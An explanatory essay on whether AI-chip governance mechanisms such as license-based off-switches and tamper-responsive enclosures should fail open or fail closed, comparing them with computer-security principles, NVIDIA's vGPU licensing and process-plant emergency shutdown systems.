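# Whether compute governance hardware should fail open or fail closed

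## The choice a chip faces when it cannot verify its permission to run

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that AI developers need. The largest AI systems train on hundreds or thousands of specialized processors, called accelerators. Accelerators are easier to control than software or data because inspectors can find them by their heavy power use, governments can restrict their export, and officials can measure how much computation they perform. Some proposals would also build in a governance chip, a circuit or security module that lets a processor run only under rules set by an outside authority. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and put embedded off-switches among those that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

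When this kind of lock cannot verify the chip's permission to run, it can either stop the processor, which is called failing closed, or let it keep running, which is called failing open. Web security calls these hard-fail and soft-fail. Engineers, companies and states have already had to make this choice for chemical plants, nuclear weapons, web browsers and identity cards. Most of the available evidence comes from their experience, because there are no failures of governance chips in service to study yet.

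### One accelerator, no valid answer

Suppose an accelerator in a data center is licensed to run for a certain time or a certain amount of computation, called the license period, before it needs new permission. Near the end of that period, the chip requests a renewal but receives no valid response.

If the chip halts, the effect depends on why it could not verify its permission. If the chip was stolen, halting stops the thief from using it, as intended. If a digger has cut the data center's cable, a lawful owner loses the use of a working machine, and its work stops until someone repairs the link or brings a license in by another route. If the authority has permanently lost its signing keys, the chip may never start again. Engineers use the term "bricking" for making a device unusable, temporarily or permanently, through software or a failed check.

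If the chip instead runs without verification, the lawful owner notices nothing. But a thief can defeat the lock by keeping the chip off the network, so a lock that fails open in this simple form restrains only people who choose to stay connected.

A longer license period postpones the choice between failing open and failing closed. A degraded mode, in which the chip runs with reduced speed or functions, is a compromise between the two, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for one when a license runs out. But a chip slow enough to be useless to a thief is probably also useless to a legitimate owner whose connection has been cut.

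### What the chip is checking

The check relies on a digital signature, which uses two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that the holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is authentic. The authority keeps the private key secret. The chip carries the public key and accepts only licenses whose signatures it can confirm with that key.

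That public key is part of the chip's root of trust, the key or component that every other check relies on and that nothing else verifies. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry, NIST's *roots of trust*, is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." An international standard quoted in an Estonian glossary, AKIT's *root of trust*, defines it as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehavior.

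A trust chain is the sequence of signatures that links a device, its firmware (the low-level software stored in it) or its license back to the root. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes such a layered arrangement. Code in a device's read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, before starting it. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting that. Trust in each layer depends on the layer below it, so if the lowest layer is faulty, none of the layers above it can be trusted.

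The same document describes attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its own identity and state that others can check. The device produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a third party acts on the result. For example, a bank's system might refuse to transact with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. A licensing authority could ask for the same evidence before renewing a chip's permission to run.

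Permission can end by expiry, a limit written into the credential from the start, or by revocation, the withdrawal of the credential before its expiry date. A revocation has to reach the device to take effect, while expiry requires no message. Petrie relies on expiry because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. His circuit is a dead man's switch that stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving.

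### Compromise, revocation and outage

A chip's permission check can fail because a compromise has made the answer untrustworthy, because the permission has been revoked, or because an outage has prevented the chip from getting an answer.

Compromise differs from the other cases because at first it causes no failure. Petrie notes that someone who steals the signing key can produce unlimited valid licenses and bypass the lock completely. The choice between failing open and failing closed arises only once the authority discovers the theft and wants chips to stop accepting the stolen key. Because that key also signed every honest owner's licenses, failing closed would halt their chips along with the thief's, while failing open would let the thief continue. Petrie's main design hardwires the public key into the chip's circuits, which leaves no evident way to make the chip reject licenses signed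 with the stolen key. Petrie would limit the damage beforehand by giving different batches of chips different keys and by requiring a quorum, meaning that a set number of independent parties must sign before permission is valid.

Revocation is simpler. The authority has decided that this chip should stop, and a lock that lets it run anyway has failed at the one thing it was for. (Whether the authority decided wisely is a separate matter.)

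An outage may be temporary or permanent. If the network is cut, Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact, and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. He also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys. This would permanently disable all the chips together, making it a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

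A chip often cannot tell whether its permission has been denied or the network is down, so designers cannot rely on it to stop in the first case and keep running in the second.

In Petrie's design, the request and the license probably both pass through the hands of the chip's owner, and the security circuit treats everything outside itself as untrusted. The signature prevents the owner from forging a license without a stolen key, but it doesn't prevent them from discarding a refusal. An owner who expects a refusal can pull out the cable, filter the traffic or move the machine into a shielded room, and the chip can't distinguish any of these from a broken router.

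A signed notice from the authority saying that an outage is under way and chips may continue would not help, because if the notice could reach the chip, so could a license. With a dead man's switch, the authority can revoke permission simply by not renewing it, so a refusal looks the same to the chip as an outage. A rule of "stop on refusal, run on silence" therefore lets whoever controls the chip's network connection decide whether it keeps running.

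A chip may also lack permission because the party that issues it has not responded. Some proposals would require several governments to sign before a large computation begins, and Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the major open questions. A government that has not signed may be refusing, or its own network may be down.

People outside the chip can often find out why it cannot verify its permission to run. The authority knows whether its servers are up, the network operator knows whether the line is down, and either can share this by telephone. It is harder to get that information into the chip by a path the owner does not control.

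### Three meanings of "fail-safe"

A request for a "fail-safe" chip is ambiguous because the term has at least three meanings, two of which are close to opposites.

"Fail safe" means denying access in computer security, but unlocking when applied to a door. The computer security usage goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. British government fire-safety guidance, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Fail-safe*, applies the term to a lock that holds while it has power and releases when the power fails. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, uses "fail secure" for a lock that stays shut when the power fails.

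Machinery engineers instead use "fail-safe" for a system that enters a safe state when it fails, meaning a condition that won't cause serious harm. The software-quality reference arc42 gives the examples of a valve that closes and a brake that engages when the control signal disappears. It also warns that spurious trips, which are shutdowns when there is no danger, can lead operators to disable the protection altogether.

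NIST's glossary defines a *fail safe* system as one that prevents damage to data, property and life when something breaks, though its security may suffer. A *fail secure* system stays in a secure state, though damage may occur. "Fail closed" and "fail open" are better terms for a chip because they describe its behavior without implying that the result is safe.

A door can fail open in one direction and closed in the other. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the 1975 principle with an emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. This works because the two groups are on opposite sides of the door. An accelerator has no such separation, since a thief who possesses it has the same physical access as its lawful owner.

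### The case for denial by default

Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting in 1965 that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access until a rule grants it. One of their two reasons for this principle is that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects in it, and it is better for an overlooked object to be locked than open.

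The second reason, and the more interesting one for chips, concerns mistakes. A flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains, so the flaw is found quickly. If the mechanism instead works by exclusion, a flaw tends to admit someone it should have kept out. That person has no reason to complain, and the failure "may go unnoticed in normal use."

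This carries over to accelerators fairly well. The owner of a wrongly halted chip will complain within the hour, while a smuggled chip that runs when it should not may go undetected for years. The assumption that a wrongful refusal is easy to fix once noticed carries over less well. An administrator can usually correct a file permission in minutes, but if somebody has destroyed the signing keys, nobody will be able to restart the halted chips, even though their owners will notice the problem immediately.

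Denial by default has since become nearly standard. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on safe and secure defaults, traces the approach to this principle. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalog of software and hardware weaknesses, gives "Failing Open" as another name for the flaw it describes. It says the flaw typically comes from wanting to "fail functional" to save money on administration and support.

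Saltzer and Schroeder are less absolute than this. They write that their eight principles serve best as warnings, not as absolute rules. They count unauthorized denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorized release and alteration of information, and give firing a bullet into a computer as one example. They also consider an owner who revokes someone's access to a file while that person is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once "may severely disrupt the user."

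### Massacci's objection

The computer scientist Fabio Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, published in 2019, took the argument apart to find what it depends on. He lays it out roughly as follows:

1. Denied access is a safe state.
2. If a system requires positive permission, and a user asks for permission and fails to get it, the system returns to denied access.
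3. So the system has failed safely.

The second step only describes how such systems work, so the argument depends on the first. Massacci argues that the first step was true in 1975 because of an assumption nobody needed to write down, that the goal of the system is to use information. Saltzer and Schroeder define access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer, and by Massacci's count all but one of the examples in their general principles concern access to information. The reasoning holds under that assumption. If Alice asks for another file and the request fails for any reason, she still has the files she had before, so she is no worse off.

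Software now also controls physical things, from refrigerators to cars. When a request to one of them fails, the user is denied control as well as access, and the object keeps doing whatever it was doing. Massacci therefore ends the revised argument by asking whether denied control is a safe state.

His first example is a heating failure in Lappeenranta, Finland, in the autumn of 2016. Attackers flooded the heating controllers of at least two buildings with internet traffic. According to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*, the controllers responded by rebooting repeatedly, so the heating never ran, when temperatures were below freezing. In a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016), the buildings' management company said that ventilation and hot water had also failed. Massacci writes of a freezing week, but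 Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) reports that the heat was off only from November 3 through November 4.

The attack cut a connection without touching the boilers or pipes, and the controllers' reaction to losing that connection stopped the heating. The dependence was avoidable, since, as ITPro's *DDoS attacks leave Finland housing without heating* points out, most energy providers can supply heat without the internet. This was an outage rather than a refused permission, so it fits Massacci's argument a little loosely, but it is close to the example of the accelerator with the cut cable. Staff ended the outage by switching the systems to manual and putting them behind firewalls. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had rejected manual access until it had phoned home. A governance chip that fails closed is built to do this, because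 a manual override for the honest owner would also work for a thief.

His second example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in service with both Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. In Massacci's reading, faulty sensors gave the anti-stall software false readings, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots tried to take control from it at 05:43:11 on March 10, 2019. Nine seconds later, the software "denied" the override, and the aircraft dived. The language of permissions is Massacci's interpretation, since the pilots were not presenting a credential. But the argument requires only a case in which software keeps control, is in a good state by its own criteria, and leaves the people on board worse off than if it had released control.

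Massacci criticizes the lack of guidance on choosing between failing open and failing closed. In a catalog for control systems, the US Department of Homeland Security tells organizations to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, without explaining how. Massacci does not conclude that systems should fail open. He thinks it looks dangerous to let people override an autopilot, and he imagines a pilot on the ground who could rescue an aircraft by satellite link and a terrorist who might use the same link to crash it.

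Accelerators fall between his two kinds of system. An accelerator outputs information, and if it halts while training a model, the owner mostly loses time and money. But other machines may act on that information. Birkholz and colleagues already list power grids, traffic control and hazardous chemical processing among the uses of attestation, with equipment that accepts commands only from requesters that pass the check. An accelerator that halts while a grid operator waits for its output is much more like the heating controller than Alice's files. The same model of chip, with the same license, could be doing either job, so whether it is safe to halt depends on what the chip is being used for.

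## AI chip licenses that stop the chip when they run out

The current proposals for AI chips that need permission to keep running date back to January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, suggested "operating licenses" for chips in data centers. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a security module blocks the chip unless the module holds a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a product key unlocks commercial software. The regulator could withhold the license if it found that the owner had acquired the chip in breach of export controls, or if the owner refused a check required by law. The module would also block chips with outdated firmware, forcing owners to install security fixes. CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build this, with most of the difficulty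 in protecting the hardware against tampering.

The detailed designs that followed fail closed, at least by default.

### Why permission has to lapse

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls a license that expires the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block any order to stop.

If the chip stops by default, the owner needs the authority's license to arrive. They will fetch it, carry it into a closed network if they have to, and complain if it is late. The choice to fail closed therefore follows from the fact that the owner has the chip and the authority doesn't, whether or not a stopped chip is safer than a running one.

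The same reasoning applies to other things an authority might want from an owner. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an owner could escape stricter rules by never installing the firmware that contains them. They propose a license that requires a minimum firmware version, so that a chip without the update stops. Petrie and colleagues describe a location check that also fails closed. The device enters a restricted mode if no trusted server nearby answers it, so whoever runs the servers could in effect shut down a device by not responding.

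The drawback is that anyone who can cut off the supply of licenses can also stop the chips. Petrie's 2025 paper covers this danger, at least for the circuits that enforce the license. One of its security goals is that nobody should be able to exploit those circuits to block legitimate use.

### A license in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out about the simplest license that could work, so that a firmware update could deliver it to existing chips within a year. Each license is a small file. It names one chip by its device ID, carries a license ID of its own, and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file, and the chip then works as follows:

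1. After starting up, the chip looks in its own memory for a license. It accepts one only if the device ID matches its own, the license ID is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a reasonable number, and the regulator's signature is valid.
2. If it finds no such license, it reports an error and does no computation until someone supplies one.
3. If it finds one, it records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
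4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. An accelerator typically runs at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second, so the license would last about a week of continuous work.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, proposed the same mechanism in the same month as CNAS and called it "offline licensing." The chip never needs a network connection, since its owner can email a list of device IDs to the regulator, get licenses back and, ideally, store several on each chip.

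To stop owners from using a license twice, the chip has to record which licenses it has used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests one-way electronic fuses, but he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds available. A chip that used one license a week would need about 260 in five years. The shortage of fuses is therefore a reason for the regulator to issue licenses with larger allowances and longer periods, even if it would otherwise prefer smaller and shorter ones. A chip that had used its last fuse could not safely accept another license.

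This design relies on security features that chips already have. Petrie acknowledges that it is vulnerable to physical attack, but he expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, removes that weakness by spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors. NVIDIA's widely used H100 accelerator has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of the chip's area. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary operations, such as sending a packet of data left or right, and the chip cannot compute correctly while blocks stop those operations.

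Each block starts by generating a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip sends the nonce to the authority, which signs a license valid for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

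Attackers in computer security usually have the advantage of needing to succeed only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to get around thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip.

However, having more blocks also makes it more likely that at least one will wrongly refuse an honest owner. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing during a license period, about 1 percent of chips would have at least one faulty block. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and he expects the methods that chip designers already use for other circuits to limit this risk.

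The design also puts a heavy load on the authority. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Under the firmware design, a million chips on weekly licenses would need fewer than two a second. An authority issuing two billion licenses a day would have to keep its signing keys in constant use on systems that are always running, so it could not lock them in a vault and take them out only occasionally.

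### When the network goes down

Under both designs, a chip can keep running during an outage only until its allowance runs out, but the designs differ in how an owner can prepare.

With the firmware license, the owner can store spare licenses on the chip. Petrie calls this stockpiling and treats it as a threat, because the owner could keep using the chip after the regulator had stopped approving licenses. He suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. But an honest owner whose cable is cut depends on the same spare licenses, so reducing them shortens the outage that the owner can work through.

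Licenses for an embedded off-switch can't be prepared in advance, because each one must be issued for a nonce that does not exist until the block generates it. Beforehand, the authority can only grant a larger allowance to a chip that is already running, which is why Petrie recommends licenses that last for days. Once the allowance runs out, somebody has to carry the nonces to the authority and bring the licenses back, which seems practical as long as the authority is still working. Petrie estimates that the nonces take up about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, so the requests from 100,000 chips would total about a gigabyte and fit on a memory stick.

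Operators of closed data centers may object to any outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, so that nothing can leak out. A diode would be enough for the firmware license once the regulator has a list of the chips, but not for the embedded design, which requires the data center to send out a new set of nonces before every renewal.

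In both designs the meter counts work instead of time, so an idle chip uses little or none of its allowance. An owner facing a long outage could therefore keep the most important machines running and rest the others. However, the authority cannot be sure when a chip will stop after its last renewal. Petrie and Aarne note that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save their allowance for later, and they suggest usage reports as a partial remedy. A license tied to a secure clock would end on a known date, but the owner could no longer ration it.

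### When the power fails too

The embedded design has a more serious weakness. The allowance starts at zero at every power-on, so a license ends when the chip loses power, whether it was issued for a week or three months. If the power drops for a minute while the network is down, every block generates a new nonce and the chips stop, because a new license cannot arrive until the network returns.

A storm or a grid failure can easily cause both problems at once. Multi-day licenses, the main proposed remedy for an outage, do not help then. Backup power for the chips would help, as would an emergency channel to the authority that works soon after the power returns. Staff would also have to avoid repairs that involve switching a machine off, although restarting a computer is often the first thing people try when it loses its connection. Restarting a large number of chips after a blackout is a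 further problem.

False alarms can have the same effect. Petrie suggests defending against electrical interference with detectors that reset the allowance when they sense an attack. After a mistaken reset, the owner would need only one renewal if the network were up, but during an outage part of the chip's logic would stop until somebody restored contact.

Petrie explains in an earlier paper that an allowance is hard to preserve because the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not. Otherwise, the owner could keep restoring an old balance. The firmware design has a milder form of this limitation. When the chip is switched off, it loses the rest of its current license but keeps unused licenses in memory, so an owner with a spare can restart at once. Each restart then uses up a license and, if the chip records licenses in fuses, some of its scarce fuses.

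Petrie sketches a variant of the embedded block that might solve the problem. Its nonce combines a fixed block ID with a permanent count of the licenses the block has used. He proposes this because the quality of a random number generator is hard to verify, but it also makes the next nonce predictable, so the authority could sign a spare license in advance for the owner to keep on site. Signing licenses in advance would make stockpiling possible again, and the variant would help only if every block on the chip used it.

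### Destroyed keys and stolen keys

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authority's signing keys, each chip with the embedded design would run until its allowance ended or its power failed, and then stop permanently. The authority could not create a new pair of keys and have the chips accept it, because the public key is part of the circuit. Petrie chose to build the key in because anyone who added it after manufacture could write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

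Recovery is easier with the firmware design. It stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could release a version with a new key, and owners of halted chips would be eager to install it. A halted chip should still be able to load the new version, because the chip checks the firmware before it checks the license. This assumes that the manufacturer still has its own signing key.

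Theft of the private keys has the opposite effect. A design that fails closed becomes open to anyone who has the stolen keys, because they can sign their own licenses. The authority may not find out for a long time, since no owner loses service. A weakness in the signature method that let attackers forge licenses would have the same effect.

Once the authority discovers the theft, it can use a different key in future chips, but it cannot fix existing chips that have the key built in. With the firmware license, the manufacturer can replace the public key through an update and make the change permanent with rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading old firmware. Honest owners would probably install the update, but the thief would not. Requiring a minimum firmware version in the license would not force the thief to update, because the thief writes the licenses and can leave the requirement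 out.

The firmware design also requires protecting a second key, the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. As Petrie notes, anyone with that key could make modified firmware appear legitimate, and that firmware could leave out the license check.

Some proposed remedies reduce one of these dangers but increase the other. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places to guard against deletion. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so he also recommends strong physical access controls and hardware security modules, which are hardened devices that store keys and sign with them.

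His remedy for theft is a quorum, which means a thief has to steal from more than one party, but the authority also needs more than one of them to be available. The 2024 paper mentions requiring agreement from two-thirds of the approved regulators, which would let the chips keep running if up to a third lost their keys or refused. Petrie and Aarne use a similar rule for changes to a chip's restrictions, to stop any single party from abusing its power by imposing excessive limits.

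Giving each batch of chips its own key is the one remedy that seems to help against both the theft and the destruction of keys. Petrie lists it as a remedy for theft, but it would also keep the other batches running if one batch's key were destroyed. This works only if the keys are kept separately. If the same staff keep them all in the same building, one break-in or fire could affect every batch.

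Petrie recommends combining different kinds of security block in one chip to protect against unknown weaknesses. If the blocks rely on different keys, a thief needs all of the keys to run the chip properly, but losing any one key would stop the chip, because it needs all of its blocks. Some of his variants rely on secrets that the chip shares with the authority. If the authority gave each block its own secret, as he advises, it would have to preserve billions of secrets for a million chips.

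### Permanent disablement after tampering

A lapsed license does no lasting damage, because the chip works again once it receives a new license. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the broader system that Petrie and colleagues propose, can add an irreversible response. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a guarantee processor, which checks the chip's work against a set of rules. The guarantee processor handles ordinary lapses. For example, it might block the chip if the owner had not installed an update for three months, and this interval can be adjusted as circumstances change. But if sensors detect an attempt to break into the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the chip's secret keys and, if so configured, permanently disables the chip.

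Whether the enclosure must disable the chip when someone tampers with it depends on the system's purpose. Petrie and Aarne explain that if the aim is only to verify what chips have done, the enclosure just needs to show signs of tampering that inspectors can find later. To support a promise about what a chip will do in the future, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. They describe doing this with a voltage surge or with very large numbers of one-way fuses, and they mention a more experimental option, a reactive material that burns out the circuits.

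A false alarm from a tamper sensor is much worse than one from a license, because it can destroy the accelerator. One of Petrie and Aarne's 25 requirements for the system is that false positives in tamper detection and rule checks should be rare, so as not to disrupt developers. The requirement sets no rate, and it covers both kinds of error even though a false positive in a rule check only interrupts work. If tamper sensors gave one false alarm per thousand chips per year, and each one destroyed an accelerator, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year.

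Some measures that make the enclosure more secure would also make false alarms more likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't block it by disabling one part, but a fault in any one sensor could then destroy a healthy chip. The sensors might detect changes in temperature, voltage and radiation around a processor that can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A battery would keep them working when the main power is off. When the battery runs down, the enclosure must either fail closed, which could destroy a chip sitting in a warehouse, or fail open, which would leave the chip unguarded.

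Petrie and colleagues limit the damage an attacker could do by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger that response remotely. Somebody who took over the licensing authority could stop every chip by withholding licenses, but could not destroy the chips.

### Reduced service after expiry

When its license runs out, a chip could enter a degraded mode instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* separates the license and the meter from "throttling actions," its term for the limits that apply when there is no valid license. These limits can affect one function and leave the others intact. Intel already sells licenses, called Intel On Demand, that unlock particular functions of its chips.

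The paper suggests metering, among other things, the traffic between chips, which is heavy when many of them work on the same model. An unlicensed chip might therefore keep its normal speed but lose its fast connection to other chips, which would be a better compromise than slowing down the whole chip. This would stop a thief from assembling a cluster to train a large model, while still letting a lawful owner run small models on single chips. It would do little against a thief who wanted only to run small models, or to sell the chips to people who did.

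Petrie and colleagues would instead let chips continue some types of work and stop others when a license runs out. They suggest a "baseline ruleset," which they compare to a bill of rights, that always allows some computation even if the authority issues no license. It might cover clusters too small to do anything highly dangerous, or specific programs that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular AI model running with its safeguards in place. If the authorities signed most of the popular models, most chips that only run finished models might never need an operating license. A power company that relied on such a model could keep using it during a licensing outage, and only new training and other general-purpose work would stop.

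A right that nobody can take away is also hard to correct. Petrie and Aarne warn that a security flaw in the baseline would remain on any chip whose owner refused to fix it. They also find it hard to say how much the baseline should allow, since a generous one would weaken the authority's control and a strict one would be almost the same as having none. Permanently approving specific models is also risky because, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a model's full danger may not become clear until long after its release.

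NVIDIA already uses a degraded mode for a commercial purpose. It sells software that lets several virtual machines share one graphics processor, and most deployments need a license from a server. According to NVIDIA's current *Licensing* documentation page, a virtual machine for AI computing that gets no license at startup has full capability for 20 minutes. Its computing performance then falls to an idle level until it gets one. If a licensed machine loses contact with the license server, it keeps full capability for seven days by default, then begins to degrade. Customers who run their own license server can change that period. In both cases, a valid license restores full capability immediately.

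The reduction can amount to a shutdown. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers an older release, describes two stages of limits on a machine without a license. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing. After 24 hours, it limits graphics to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working, which leaves the machine on but effectively unusable for AI.

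NVIDIA's software starts at full capability and reduces performance later, whereas chips with Petrie's embedded design start with no capability. Restarting is still a problem in both designs. A licensed NVIDIA machine that loses its connection has seven days before it loses performance, but if it restarts during the outage, it can't get a license at startup and apparently has only 20 minutes.

Customers can avoid that situation in several ways. They can place a license server in their own data center, and NVIDIA lets them link as many as nine, so that another takes over if the main one fails. A machine with no network connection can use a license file that somebody installs on it, which is a working example of the hand-carried license. A governance authority could adopt both license files and backup servers. Letting owners run a license server would be riskier, because a smuggler could take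 the server along with the chips.

Lawful customers still sometimes fail to get a license. NVIDIA's known-issue notice, *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, describes refusals when the clocks of the customer's machine and the license server differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them has not adjusted for daylight saving time. NVIDIA calls this expected behavior. The same mistake could affect many machines on the same night, although customers whose machines already held a license would presumably have the seven days to correct it.

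NVIDIA can allow long grace periods because it is mostly protecting its revenue and its customers have signed contracts. For some uses of the software, the machine doesn't request a license, and NVIDIA relies on the license agreement alone. An authority trying to stop smuggled chips has no contract with the people who hold them, and it may be unwilling to allow seven days of full performance.

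## Emergency shutdown systems in process plants

Refineries, chemical works and gas platforms have shutdown systems that fail closed. The designers calculate how often a system will fail to stop a plant in danger, and how often it will stop a safe one. Their formulas also show how much extra components help, and when adding more stops helping.

### Sensor, logic and valve

A plant's ordinary control system keeps pressure, temperature and flow within their normal range. A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that acts when ordinary control is not enough. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) divides it into sensors, a logic solver (usually a specialized computer) and final elements, which are often valves. In one of the textbook's examples, a sensor measures the pressure in a tank, and the logic solver compares it with a limit set above the alarm level. If the pressure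 passes that limit, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which causes a large shutdown valve to close.

Most plants follow a rule called de-energize-to-trip. As the engineering firm Kenexis explains, energy such as air pressure holds a valve in its normal position, and when that energy is lost, a spring moves the valve to its safe position. A broken wire or a dead power supply therefore has the same effect as a real command to stop. Sensors can follow the same principle. Lundteigen describes a sensor that detects an internal fault and sends a value outside its valid range, which signals to the logic solver that the reading is unreliable.

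Petrie's off-switch for AI chips follows the same rule, with licenses in place of electricity.

### When stopping is dangerous

The rule suits a plant whose safe state is shutdown. Lundteigen puts oil and gas facilities in this group because many of their hazards escalate quickly if the process keeps running. The rule is also easy to follow there, since a spring alone can close a valve during a blackout.

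Other processes have to keep going. A nuclear power plant must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft must fly on to an airport. Some chemical plants must keep running until a reaction is complete, because interrupting it could cause a runaway, in which the reaction heats itself faster and faster. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that reactions that give off heat may need cooling and stirring throughout, so losing either one can cause a runaway.

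In these cases, the safety system has to take action. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* gives the examples of starting a pump and injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction. These actions need energy when the normal supply may have failed, so the plant also needs batteries, standby supplies or stored compressed air. HSE considers such systems particularly vulnerable to a single fault that disables several parts at once.

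Even when stopping is the right response, a plant doesn't have to stop everything. Lundteigen describes offshore platforms with several levels of shutdown. The lowest level stops machinery and closes valves around particular equipment but leaves the electricity on. Higher levels cut the main power, and in the most severe emergencies the system eventually disconnects the batteries too.

### The two errors

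A shutdown system can fail to trip on demand, when a real danger arises, or trip spuriously, when there is none.

Operators notice a spurious trip at once because the plant stops, but a valve that has rusted open may go unnoticed until somebody tests it or an emergency occurs. Engineers call the valve's fault a dangerous undetected failure. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same difference in computer systems, where wrongly granted access is harder to detect than wrongly denied access.

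Two international standards set out how to manage these errors. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by the average probability of failing on demand. Level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, which allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For comparison, HSE typically assumes that a human operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten.

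The standards give spurious trips less attention. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. But in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) points out that neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 provides a formula for calculating it. Ye adds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement because a spurious trip comes from what IEC 61508 calls a "safe failure." The term is misleading for any process that is dangerous to stop. Ye notes that even where stopping is safe, someone must investigate the trip and restart the plant, which creates opportunities for mistakes.

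### How voting changes the errors

Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves, one after the other. If either closes, the flow stops, so the pair is more likely than a single valve to work in an emergency. But a mistaken closure of either valve also stops the flow, so the pair causes about twice as many spurious trips. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting, because one vote is enough to stop the process. In two-out-of-two voting, the process stops only if both components signal a shutdown. This prevents most spurious trips, but one component that fails to respond disables the protection.

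Ye gives general formulas for both errors, which reduce to the following for four common arrangements of identical sensors that fail independently:

| Votes needed to trip | Probability of failing on demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One out of one | λ<sub>DU</sub>T / 2 | λ<sub>S</sub> |
| One out of two | (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)<sup>2</sup> / 3 | 2λ<sub>S</sub> |
| Two out of two | λ<sub>DU</sub>T | 2λ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup>R |
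| Two out of three | (λ<sub>DU</sub>T)<sup>2</sup> | 6λ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup>R |

Here λ<sub>DU</sub> is the rate of dangerous undetected failures of one sensor, per year, and T is the time between tests, in years. The rate at which one sensor wrongly votes to stop is λ<sub>S</sub>, also per year, and R is the average time to repair it, in years. These approximations hold when λ<sub>DU</sub>T and λ<sub>S</sub>R are much smaller than 1.

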